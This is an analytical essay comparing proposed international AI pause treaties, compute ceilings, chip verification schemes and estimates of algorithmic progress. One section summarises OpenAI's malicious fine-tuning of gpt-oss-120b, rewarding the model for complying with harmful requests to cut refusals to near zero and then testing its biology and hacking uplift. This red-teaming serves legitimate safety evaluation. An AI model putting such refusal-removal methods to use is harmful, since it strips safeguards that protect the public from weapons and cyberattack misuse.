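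The most developed of these plans appeared in early October 2026, when more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models, probably for about ten years. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs.

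Such a chip is possible because training needs the backward pass and inference doesn't. Some inference-only chips would also have one approved model's design and parameters built into the circuits. In an article in Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen say such chips already exist but sell poorly because models go out of date quickly. If nobody could train a successor, a chip tied to one model would be a much better investment. But any flaw found later in the model would be harder to correct.

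Old chips would remain a problem for several years, until growing production of the new ones allowed the plan to phase them out. In the meantime, inspectors would have to find the old chips and check that their owners weren't using them for training. The hardwired pause would therefore need much the same tools as the MIRI draft, including the unfinished ones. Fithian is optimistic about finding the chips because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to claim deductions. Tax records work for finding companies' chips in ordinary times, but a government that wanted to hide chips could falsify them.

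The plan's main advantage is that cheating would have to be on a large scale to matter. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes for an H100, 100,000 chips would perform between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^27 operations in that time, and Astra's chips may well have been faster. A cheater who wanted to pass the frontier would therefore need more than a thousand times the compute that breaks the MIRI ceiling. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run prohibited under the MIRI draft in 12 days, but it would need over thirty years to match the compute used to train Astra.

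That comparison holds for today's methods. If training efficiency triples every year, as the MIRI drafters estimate, a run equal to Astra's would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP after five years, and the same 1,000 chips could finish it in about seven weeks. Eichengreen and his colleagues acknowledge this problem in Mint, where they write that a decade's pause is possible "depending on factors such as the pace of gains in AI training efficiency". They also warn that countries might not keep to a pause without a thorough census of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips to stay unexplained. If one government controlled a tenth of those, it would have a fleet equal to the one that trained Astra.

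The hardwired pause also leaves the most capable existing models in use and lets their owners run them on ever more chips. Holliday suggests limiting those chips to models that have passed safety standards, so the plan relies on safety testing of frontier models. People who think present models are safe enough to sell will see this as a way to stop development while giving up little, but those worried by what the models can already do, such as break into computer systems, will see more copies of dangerous models. The MIRI ceiling doesn't remove existing models either, but it prevents anyone from training new ones of that size.

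The plan suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" instead of an exempt laboratory. Researchers there could use training-capable chips for declared work that others can inspect. Another drawback, according to the article in Mint, is that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrain them.

### A clock on the agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper, examines Plan A, a scenario in which the pause comes at a much higher level of capability. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Model capability determines when they pause, and the chip count is used to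 check that both sides have stopped.

The paper finds that this arrangement weakens over time even if everyone complies, because both sides keep acquiring compute during the pause. A government that cheated later could pass the frozen frontier faster than one that cheated at the start. If each side's stock of chips doubled, a secret project using the same share would need half the time. Monitors would have less warning each year, and staying in the agreement would become less attractive. Plan A needs 60 months of cooperation. By the paper's calculations, cooperation can last only through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much as assumed, and can't begin if it costs twice as much.

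Under the hardwired pause, the stock of chips that can train AI models would shrink while the pause lasted. A treaty like the MIRI draft also tracks new chips and monitors existing ones, but it lets owners keep using them, so the stock could keep growing to the extent that production continues.

Another 2026 forum proposal, *AI breakout time*, would design the whole agreement around the warning period, following the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to build a weapon after it stopped complying. For AI the equivalent would be:

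breakout time ≈ compute needed for a dangerous model ÷ speed of the chips a cheater could gather

Negotiators could then choose how many months of warning they want and limit chips accordingly. The Iran deal collapsed, but the post attributes this mainly to politics rather than the deal's design, and notes that the United States has historically had far worse relations with Iran than with China. The first term of the formula is a harder problem. Physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb takes, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so a promised six months of warning might turn out to be two weeks.

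### Rules about what the chips are doing

Limits can also apply to activities. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes four options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute for inference. This requirement needs no FLOP threshold, and better algorithms can't weaken it. It would also stop harmless training, including small safety experiments, so it suits a pause of months better than one of decades.

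AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could therefore check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own, or limits on post-training.

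Such inspectors would also learn nearly everything a rival might want to know, a problem Daley describes for verification in general. And they could work only in laboratories that governments know about, so a treaty that relied on whole-lab inspection would still need someone to count chips elsewhere to find secret projects.

### Bans that give no number

In a June 2026 article in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti, now chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. Unlike his 2023 treaty, the article contains no compute figure, but a magazine article doesn't need one, so he may not have changed his mind about thresholds. He still relies on the physical scale of AI for enforcement, pointing to the narrow chip supply chain and to data centres that satellites can see.

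A proposed ban attracts a broader coalition when it sets no compute threshold. In the autumn of 2025, those calling for a prohibition included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser under a Democratic president, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Persuasion also reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits, up to a ban. Few of them would have agreed as easily on a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which requires a technical argument and would block ordinary commercial models.

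Such a ban covers small dangerous training runs as well as large ones, and progress in algorithms can't make it obsolete. But inspectors still need something they can check. For example, the open letter of March 2023, mentioned in Nautilus, asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and inspectors can't verify even that comparison before a model exists. The MIRI draft combines this kind of ban with its thresholds.

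In his Persuasion article, Miotti also writes that within a few years, the resources needed to build superintelligence could become small enough that monitoring is impossible. If that happened, nobody could enforce a ban on superintelligence or a compute ceiling.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Limit | What is counted | What crossing it brings | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
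| Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* | No figure; falls over time | Compute used to train an AI | Prohibited | The technology would kill everyone; algorithms improve |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | 10^24 | Training compute | Only MAGIC may train | End the corporate race, spare most AI work |
| Miotti, treaty text | 10^21 and 10^24 | 32-bit operations | Safeguards above the first; ban on training, possession and use above the second | Compute as a proxy until human-level AI is safe to build |
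| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 | Training compute | Joint laboratory only above the first; nobody above the second | Safety and alignment research in one place |
| Trager and others | 10^24 | Training compute | Regulation by certified states | Common standards backed by trade |
| PauseAI (2024) | 10^25, with other criteria | FLOP, parameters and expected capability | Evaluation decides whether work continues | Compute alone is an imperfect guide to risk |
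| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold | Training compute | Three audits; institutes may pause development | Usable now and adaptable to new research |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A threshold adjusted by tests | FLOP | Training stops | Compute is measurable before danger appears |
| Hardwired pause (Mint) | No new training-capable chips, for about ten years | Chips | Manufacture prohibited | Cheating at frontier scale is hard to hide |
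| Plan A (*Agreements Have a Clock*) | Level of top human experts | Capability, checked through chips | Development pauses for five years | Avoid a race to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project, first option | No frontier improvement | Share of compute spent on inference | Training prohibited for a time | Simple to enforce |
| Miotti (Persuasion) | No figure | Development of superintelligence | Prohibited | Humans could not control it |

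Three of the proposals in the table share the MIRI draft's figure of 10^24 FLOP but agree on little else. Two proposals, Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft, set an outright ban at that level, but they are two years apart. In 2023 the figure was about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. By the time MIRI adopted it, the largest known training run was about 500 times bigger than the limit. The ceiling had become much stricter relative to the frontier, although better algorithms let developers build more capable models under it. If Miotti's treaty had come into force in November 2023 and its ceiling had fallen threefold a year to keep pace with algorithms, the ceiling would have been close to 10^23 FLOP when the MIRI draft appeared.

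Much of the remaining difference comes from where each author expects danger to begin. MIRI doesn't know which scale of training is dangerous, so its draft would set the limit well below the scale of present models. The hardwired pause treats approved frontier models as tolerable and would stop the next ones. Plan A would let AI reach the level of top experts first. The auditing proposals assume that people can recognise an unacceptable risk in a particular model soon enough to act, but the outright bans reject that assumption.

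Caution favors a low limit, but a higher one is easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), the announcement of their paper on catching GPUs, that every policy may have a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or chips below which runs are too small to police. If satellites were the only means of enforcement, the limit would have to be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the most that a site too small for them to detect could do in a year. Only the very largest training runs of 2025 would have exceeded it. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors, registries and searches for much smaller clusters. A limit at the present frontier would require far fewer of these, but a government that chose it would have to be confident that the present frontier is safe.

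## Are models trained below the limit safe?

Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP partly because it lies "below the level at which we expect AIs to be dangerous (given current algorithms)". They assume that a new model trained from scratch with at most 10^24 FLOP, using the methods of mid-2025, will not be dangerous. They add that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

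The treaty depends more on the claim about 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors read the code of every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the technical agency can pause a run, so someone might notice a dangerous model in that range. Nobody inspects runs below 10^22 FLOP, so if the drafters are wrong about those models, people might not find out until one causes harm.

### Safe from what?

A model could be dangerous in very different ways. It might be able to wipe out humanity. It might be far less capable than that but still help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Or it might do neither, but speed up AI research so much that limits on hardware stop mattering.

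The drafters intend the ceiling to prevent extinction. AI research concerns them because it could lead to extinction, but they expect humanity to survive weapons and cyberattacks. Their central assumption could therefore hold even if a model under the ceiling helped a criminal write malware, but it would be wrong if a model under the ceiling could replace a research team, even one that never directly hurt anyone.

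Most published tests measure how much a model can help with weapons and hacking. They also give some evidence about extinction risk, because a model that can't get through a small practice network could not overpower the world's governments. But a model could be an excellent hacker and still be nowhere near able to destroy humanity.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The most thorough public test of a model near the ceiling was of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. Training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the ceiling. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours of training, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their 8-bit peak, and half that if they used 16-bit numbers. On either estimate, the run would have been illegal under the MIRI draft. If the model is safe, one built the same way with a fifth of the compute probably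 is too.

Before the release, a team at OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning. They first used a short stage of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. This cut refusals to almost zero without hurting the model's general ability.

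For biology, they trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist questions on subjects such as molecular cloning. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, plant errors in real laboratory protocols, and rewarded gpt-oss for finding them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text.

They measured the results against OpenAI's own "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

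The attacked model outscored human experts, who got only about 20%, on long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. It scored below a strong expert's 54% at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse than o3 on all the team's other biology tests. The two models scored about the same on four more tests that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

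The attack improved the model's hacking very little. Wallace and colleagues used five "cyber ranges", emulated networks in which an intruder has to chain several steps together. They expected a professional to solve all five, but no model they tried, including o3, solved any without hints. On professional-level puzzles the attacked model improved slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and the team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. It usually failed for reasons that had little to do with security: it lost track of time limits, misused its tools, or abandoned an approach that was working.

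According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal committee reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after fine-tuning with some of the industry's best training tools.

This is fairly good evidence for the drafters' position, partly because Wallace and colleagues assumed a well-funded attacker, with at least a million dollars to spend on chips. At 2024 rental prices, a million dollars buys about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, fourteen times what the MIRI draft allows for post-training. An attacker who obeyed the treaty, or who had only 16 hidden chips and a few months, could do much less.

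The results should be read with caution. OpenAI was testing its own product and used the results in deciding to release it. The team also admits that its training sets were small, that its software around the model was basic, and that more pre-training on the biology documents it had filtered out might have helped. However, OpenAI's o4-mini, whose pre-training included about twice as much biology, did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests, which is some evidence that more pre-training would not have helped.

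The margin in biology also looks small. Weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. The attacked version of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 was only three months older than ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of o3 or ChatGPT Agent, so outsiders don't know how many FLOP separated a model below High from one at High in the summer of 2025.

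The team didn't test whether the model could speed up AI research. It judged the model "not close" to High in self-improvement and thought a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. The team was probably right, given how badly the model managed its time in the hacking tests. But AI research matters more to the treaty than hacking does, and the evidence about it is a developer's judgement.

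### Closer to the line

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open models, and compute estimates exist for each of these models or a close relative. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of models and their training data, lists active parameters and token counts for models from the Chinese developers Alibaba (two Qwen3 models) and Moonshot (Kimi K2). Applying the rule of six operations per parameter per token to these figures gives the models' pre-training compute.

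| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the ceiling | Result in Wallace and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 × 10^23 (pre-training) | 0.65 | No test |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 | No test |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 (pre-training) | 3 | Level with the attacked gpt-oss on laboratory know-how |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 | Slightly worse than the attacked gpt-oss at finding protocol errors |
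| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 (pre-training) | 4.8 | A Qwen3 reasoning model was level on written weapons questions |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 | Mostly below o3, even after the attack |

The team tested the three rival models without first attacking them, so it probably understated what they could do if misused. A bigger problem for the treaty is that the table has no results for the two models trained with compute at or below the limit. Every model with a result used at least three times that much.

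We can infer the safety of a smaller model from that of a larger one built with the same methods, because among such models more compute reliably means more ability. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same 36 trillion tokens as a larger Qwen3 model, but with about a seventh of the compute. The smaller model should therefore be weaker, and if the larger one isn't dangerous, the smaller one almost certainly isn't. The inference is less reliable when the smaller model was trained on text written by a much stronger model, because some of its ability then comes from compute that isn't counted in its total.

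The drafters cite no tests of models trained at 10^22. They seem to rely on the absence of any known disaster, and that argument has some merit. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, an essay on the variety of AI models, points out that many of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, would cost at most a few thousand dollars to train today. That is about the price of 10^22 operations. People have used such models in ordinary software for years, and a tendency to cause catastrophes would probably have shown up. But many of these models are old or do a single job, such as sorting text into categories, so their record is weaker evidence about a general-purpose model trained at 10^22 with the newest methods.

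### How good can a legal model be?

Developers seldom publish enough about their 2026 models for anyone to count the operations used in training, so the best-documented models near the limit still date from 2025. Their benchmark scores suggest what a permitted model could do.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 139.6 and Qwen3-235B scores 139.3, give or take several points. GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, scores 125.8, although it was trained with about four times as much compute as either. Epoch AI puts o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, at about 140. So in mid-2025, a developer with five times the legal compute could match a good commercial model from half a year earlier and easily beat the best model from two years earlier.

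DeepSeek-R1 came even closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that R1, trained with four times the permitted compute, matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

A model as good as gpt-oss would fit under the ceiling if its developer could train it with a fifth of the compute. At the threefold yearly improvement that the MIRI draft assumes, that would take about 18 months, until early 2027. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model has lately been falling at least 16-fold a year. At that rate, a model as good as gpt-oss could fit under the ceiling by around March 2026.

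A legal model at the end of 2026 might well match gpt-oss or possibly surpass it, but it would still be far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, and the gap between Astra and gpt-oss is nearly twice the gap between gpt-oss and GPT-4. If Astra can't destroy humanity, a legal model can't either. The comparison with Astra is less reassuring about weapons and hacking, because a legal model equal to gpt-oss would start from the thin biology margin that OpenAI measured in 2025, and attackers have had another year to improve their methods.

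Wallace and colleagues expected something like this. They warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High.

### What the government tests add

Government laboratories have tested newer open models and found them stronger. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, the test used nine benchmarks across five areas and placed the model near GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

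Two governments also tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and as Opus 4.5 on long exercises in simulated networks. That put it four to seven months behind the best closed models, while earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. The US government's CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but rated it well below the strongest closed American models.

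To judge the ceiling by these results, we have to guess how much compute was used to train the models. The Chinese flagships of 2025 in the table above used three to five times the ceiling, and their successors probably used more. V4 Pro would be legal only if DeepSeek had trained it with less than a third of V3's compute, which is hard to believe of a much stronger model. The tests therefore don't show that any legal model is dangerous.

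They do show how fast hacking ability is improving in models trained just above the limit. In August 2025, OpenAI found almost no practical hacking ability when it tested gpt-oss. In April 2026, according to AISI, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, and the results prompted international warnings. If open models follow four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November 2026. In October, Epoch AI placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which roughly fits that estimate. The training compute of a model like that may be only a few multiples of 10^24 above the legal limit, or ten or twenty times above it. The difference matters a great deal if the limit is meant to prevent cyberattacks, and published evaluations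 would be much more useful to treaty drafters if they listed training compute beside the scores.

### Harmless models above the line

The ceiling can also fail by banning models that pose no serious danger. Single-purpose scientific models would be the most obvious examples, but few of them seem to need that much compute. *AI's Never Just One Thing* observes that recent models for specific tasks, such as reading text from images or analysing genetic data, mostly use modest amounts of compute. Their success depends more on the right data and a well-defined problem than on computing power.

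The protein model xTrimoPGLM is a partial exception. It took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a successor could need an exemption even if it used less than twice as much compute. It is hard to imagine a protein model planning the destruction of humanity or doing AI research. But it could still be harmful, because a tool that helps chemists design a useful protein might help somebody else design a toxin. FLOP count is a poor measure of this risk of misuse, because a small model trained on hazardous biology data could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on weather records.

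Far more of the harmless models above the ceiling are general-purpose, such as Falcon 180B. Epoch AI lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Yi Lightning, a Chinese chatbot, as trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times the ceiling. Both were fairly ordinary products in 2024. The ceiling would have blocked these and dozens of other models without reducing the risk of extinction.

The drafters can accept this, since they set the limit with later models in mind. But it means that the record of past models can't show where the danger begins, only that it lies beyond them.

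### The case that 10^24 is too high

Critics who want a lower limit can point out that Bilge's and Miotti's treaties begin to restrict training at lower levels. They can also point out that the drafters' assumption holds for the methods of mid-2025, while a treaty would begin with whatever methods exist when it takes effect. The agency could keep newer techniques out of monitored runs by leaving them off the approved list, but only if it is willing to make developers work with outdated methods.

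A single counterexample would disprove the drafters' claim that every new model trained below the limit is safe. A laboratory could afford to look for one. It could pre-train a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, using the best methods it knows, and then use 9 × 10^22 FLOP for malicious fine-tuning in biology and hacking. The total stays under the limit, and the chips would cost about $700,000 at 2024 prices. If the resulting model reached High, the limit would have failed to prevent serious misuse.

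The drafters could still answer that they never promised to stop misuse, but a similar test of AI research would be harder to dismiss. Evaluators could give the model real research problems and a fixed supply of chips, then compare its progress with that of human engineers. If a model trained below the limit made those engineers, for example, three times as productive at improving training methods, the limit would be too high to serve its purpose. A null result would be weaker evidence, since a more skilled attacker might succeed where the laboratory had failed. Even so, negotiators would learn more from people trying to make the model dangerous than from the present evidence, which comes only from models above the limit.

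### The case that it is needlessly low

Some supporters of a ban would set the limit a thousand times higher. According to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, plans by Miotti and by Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the essay *Keep the Future Human*, prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP. Miotti's plan is separate from his 2023 treaty. The two plans don't treat all training below that limit as safe, since developers would need a licence or have to accept monitoring from 10^25 FLOP. Still, their prohibition begins at about the scale of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model on Epoch AI's index in the autumn of 2026.

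The argument for a higher limit rests on the record of the models already above 10^24. Data on everyday harm is limited, but Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of the year. A low limit would also prevent anyone from training another ordinary chatbot from scratch at the scale of the larger Llama 3.

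The poll is weak evidence about the most serious risks. A survey can measure common harms such as stolen passwords, but not a rare catastrophe that hasn't happened yet or an intrusion that the victim hasn't noticed. Anthropic also runs Fable 5 on computers it controls, so it can refuse requests and cut off users. No one could do that with a model whose parameters anyone can download.

Opponents of a low ceiling would need good reason to think that no model between 10^24 and their own proposed limit will become dangerous while the treaty lasts, whatever methods developers find in that time. The harmlessness of past models is not enough to show this. Alternatively, they could show that tests would catch a dangerous model before anyone stole or misused it, as licensing assumes. No one has shown either claim, and the hacking results of April 2026 count against the first.

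How low the ceiling needs to be also depends on which danger it has to prevent. Someone worried only about extinction can reasonably say that 10^24 is much stricter than the evidence of 2026 requires. A higher ceiling is harder to justify for someone worried about weapons or hacking, because models a few times over the ceiling were already close to OpenAI's High level for biology in 2025. The danger that AI will speed up AI research is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month by October 2026. Those agents probably run on models far above the ceiling, and heavy use doesn't prove that research is going faster. But if it is, a limit of 10^27 would allow the kind of model that the MIRI drafters most want to prevent, even if that model couldn't destroy humanity by itself.

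## How fast does algorithmic progress wear down a fixed limit?

A developer who stays under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can train a better model each year, because methods and data keep improving. A short formula estimates how much better. Suppose the compute needed for any given ability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a run of C operations can do what would take far more compute today:

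equivalent of the limit after t years = C × g^t

Let D be the compute that some ability requires today. The ability comes within the limit when C × g^t reaches D, so:

years until it fits under the limit = ln(D ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose C is the MIRI ceiling and D is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. D is 500 times C, and the natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2. If g is 3, its natural logarithm is about 1.1, and the answer is 5.7 years. The table repeats this calculation for a range of published rates. Its last column shows how soon a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22, the Monitored Threshold.

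| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a 5 × 10^26 model fits under 10^24 | Years until a 10^24 model fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The dates in the middle column, counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025, range from January 2027 at the fastest rate to early 2031 at the slowest.

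The choice of D matters less than the choice of g. A model of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-6 Astra, would take about eight months longer than Grok 4 to fit under the ceiling at the threefold rate and two months longer at the sixtyfold rate. But D can be wrong by more than this factor of two. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Matching Grok 4 therefore needed only about 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the ceiling, and a model that capable would fit under it in 4.2 years at the threefold rate instead of 5.7.

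### The threefold estimate

Researchers first measured algorithmic progress on image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a model to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute required halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the result depends on the target. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods seem to add little. The same early methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the improvement there seems to come from better methods. The targets relevant to a treaty are hard, so a slow rate measured on an easy target may be too reassuring.

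The MIRI draft takes its rate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores for predicting text, such as Wikipedia articles. They began with a scaling law, in which P is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants:

loss = A ÷ P^a + B ÷ T^b

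They then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if P and T were larger than they are, by a percentage that compounds each year. For example, a new design with 10 billion parameters might predict text as well as an older design with 15 billion. Fitting the formula to the data gives the growth rates of effective P and effective T. Since compute is roughly 6 × P × T, adding these two rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

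"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most people round to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A 500-fold gap in compute would close in about eleven years at the slow end of that range and in a little over three at the fast end.

The true uncertainty is probably wider. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the same study with updated data. Parker Whitfill, who helped produce a rival estimate, objects that the method treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given time, and argues that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. The study also leaves out post-training, so it misses the reasoning models that have driven much of the progress since 2024.

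*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists two other figures close to three. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of the price of using AI models found threefold. The price study measured the cost of running finished models, so it is weak evidence about the cost of training them.

### Sixfold, and from sixteen to sixty

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a single capability score, which they built from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on its compute and on the quality of its methods:

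score = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes built in the same way. Only three such families were available, all from Meta, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

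Estimated separately for each model family, algorithmic progress is about fivefold a year for the first Llama models, fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. The researchers are suspicious of the last figure but found no strong reason to drop it. With error bars, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

By the same figures, if research continued under a ceiling, permitted models' scores might rise by about 0.3 a year at a fixed amount of compute. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so at that rate a gain as large as the difference between them would take about three and a half years. With the researchers' range of 0.1 to 0.5 for the yearly gain, it could take anywhere from two to ten years.

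MIRI's December 2025 estimate is much higher because it measures something different, which MIRI calls catch-up progress. This is how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls after someone first reaches it. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, it found the first model to reach that level and each later model that did so with less compute, then drew a line through them.

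The slopes of those lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. An average weighted toward the better-documented levels was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

The 30,000-fold slope shows how fragile the method is. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Training methods did not become ten times more efficient in that week. A critic in the comments argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both known for using compute inefficiently. MIRI reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection.

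Other objections still stand. Developers may have tuned recent models to do well on these benchmarks, and some test questions may have leaked into training data. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which the training total doesn't include. The critic nonetheless agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. Both sides then made forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released in September 2025 and trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI expected that one year after its release, the least compute needed to match it would be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic expected 3 × 10^23. These are only two informed forecasts, but under either one, a model of the same ability could be trained with compute well below the ceiling.

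Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute and beat it on benchmarks. MIRI estimates that the newer model took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so in less than a year the compute needed for that level of ability fell from several times the legal limit to below it. The newer model writes much longer answers, but the base versions of the two models, before either was trained to reason at length, were also nearly equal.

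A month after the draft appeared with its threefold figure, its first author, Aaron Scher, gave MIRI's overall guess for algorithmic progress in the coming year as 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. At the 20-fold rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 could be trained under the ceiling after less than five months of progress, compared with 13 months at the threefold rate.

### Which rate applies to a treaty?

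After comparing these studies, Epoch AI guesses that algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. It attributes the disagreement between studies mainly to a shortage of data, since few developers publish their compute and benchmarks seldom stay useful for long. The studies also differ in which models they include. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues leaves out distilled models, which developers train on the output of a stronger model, because they benefit from compute that isn't in their own totals. MIRI includes them, arguing that future developers will use existing models too.

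For a treaty, MIRI's choice makes more sense when estimating how soon someone could legally match an existing model, because such models would stay in use and developers could learn from them. The catch-up rate is less relevant to a superintelligence that nobody has built, because there is no stronger model to copy and no proof that a particular approach works. Legal models would probably approach the old frontier quickly and then improve more slowly.

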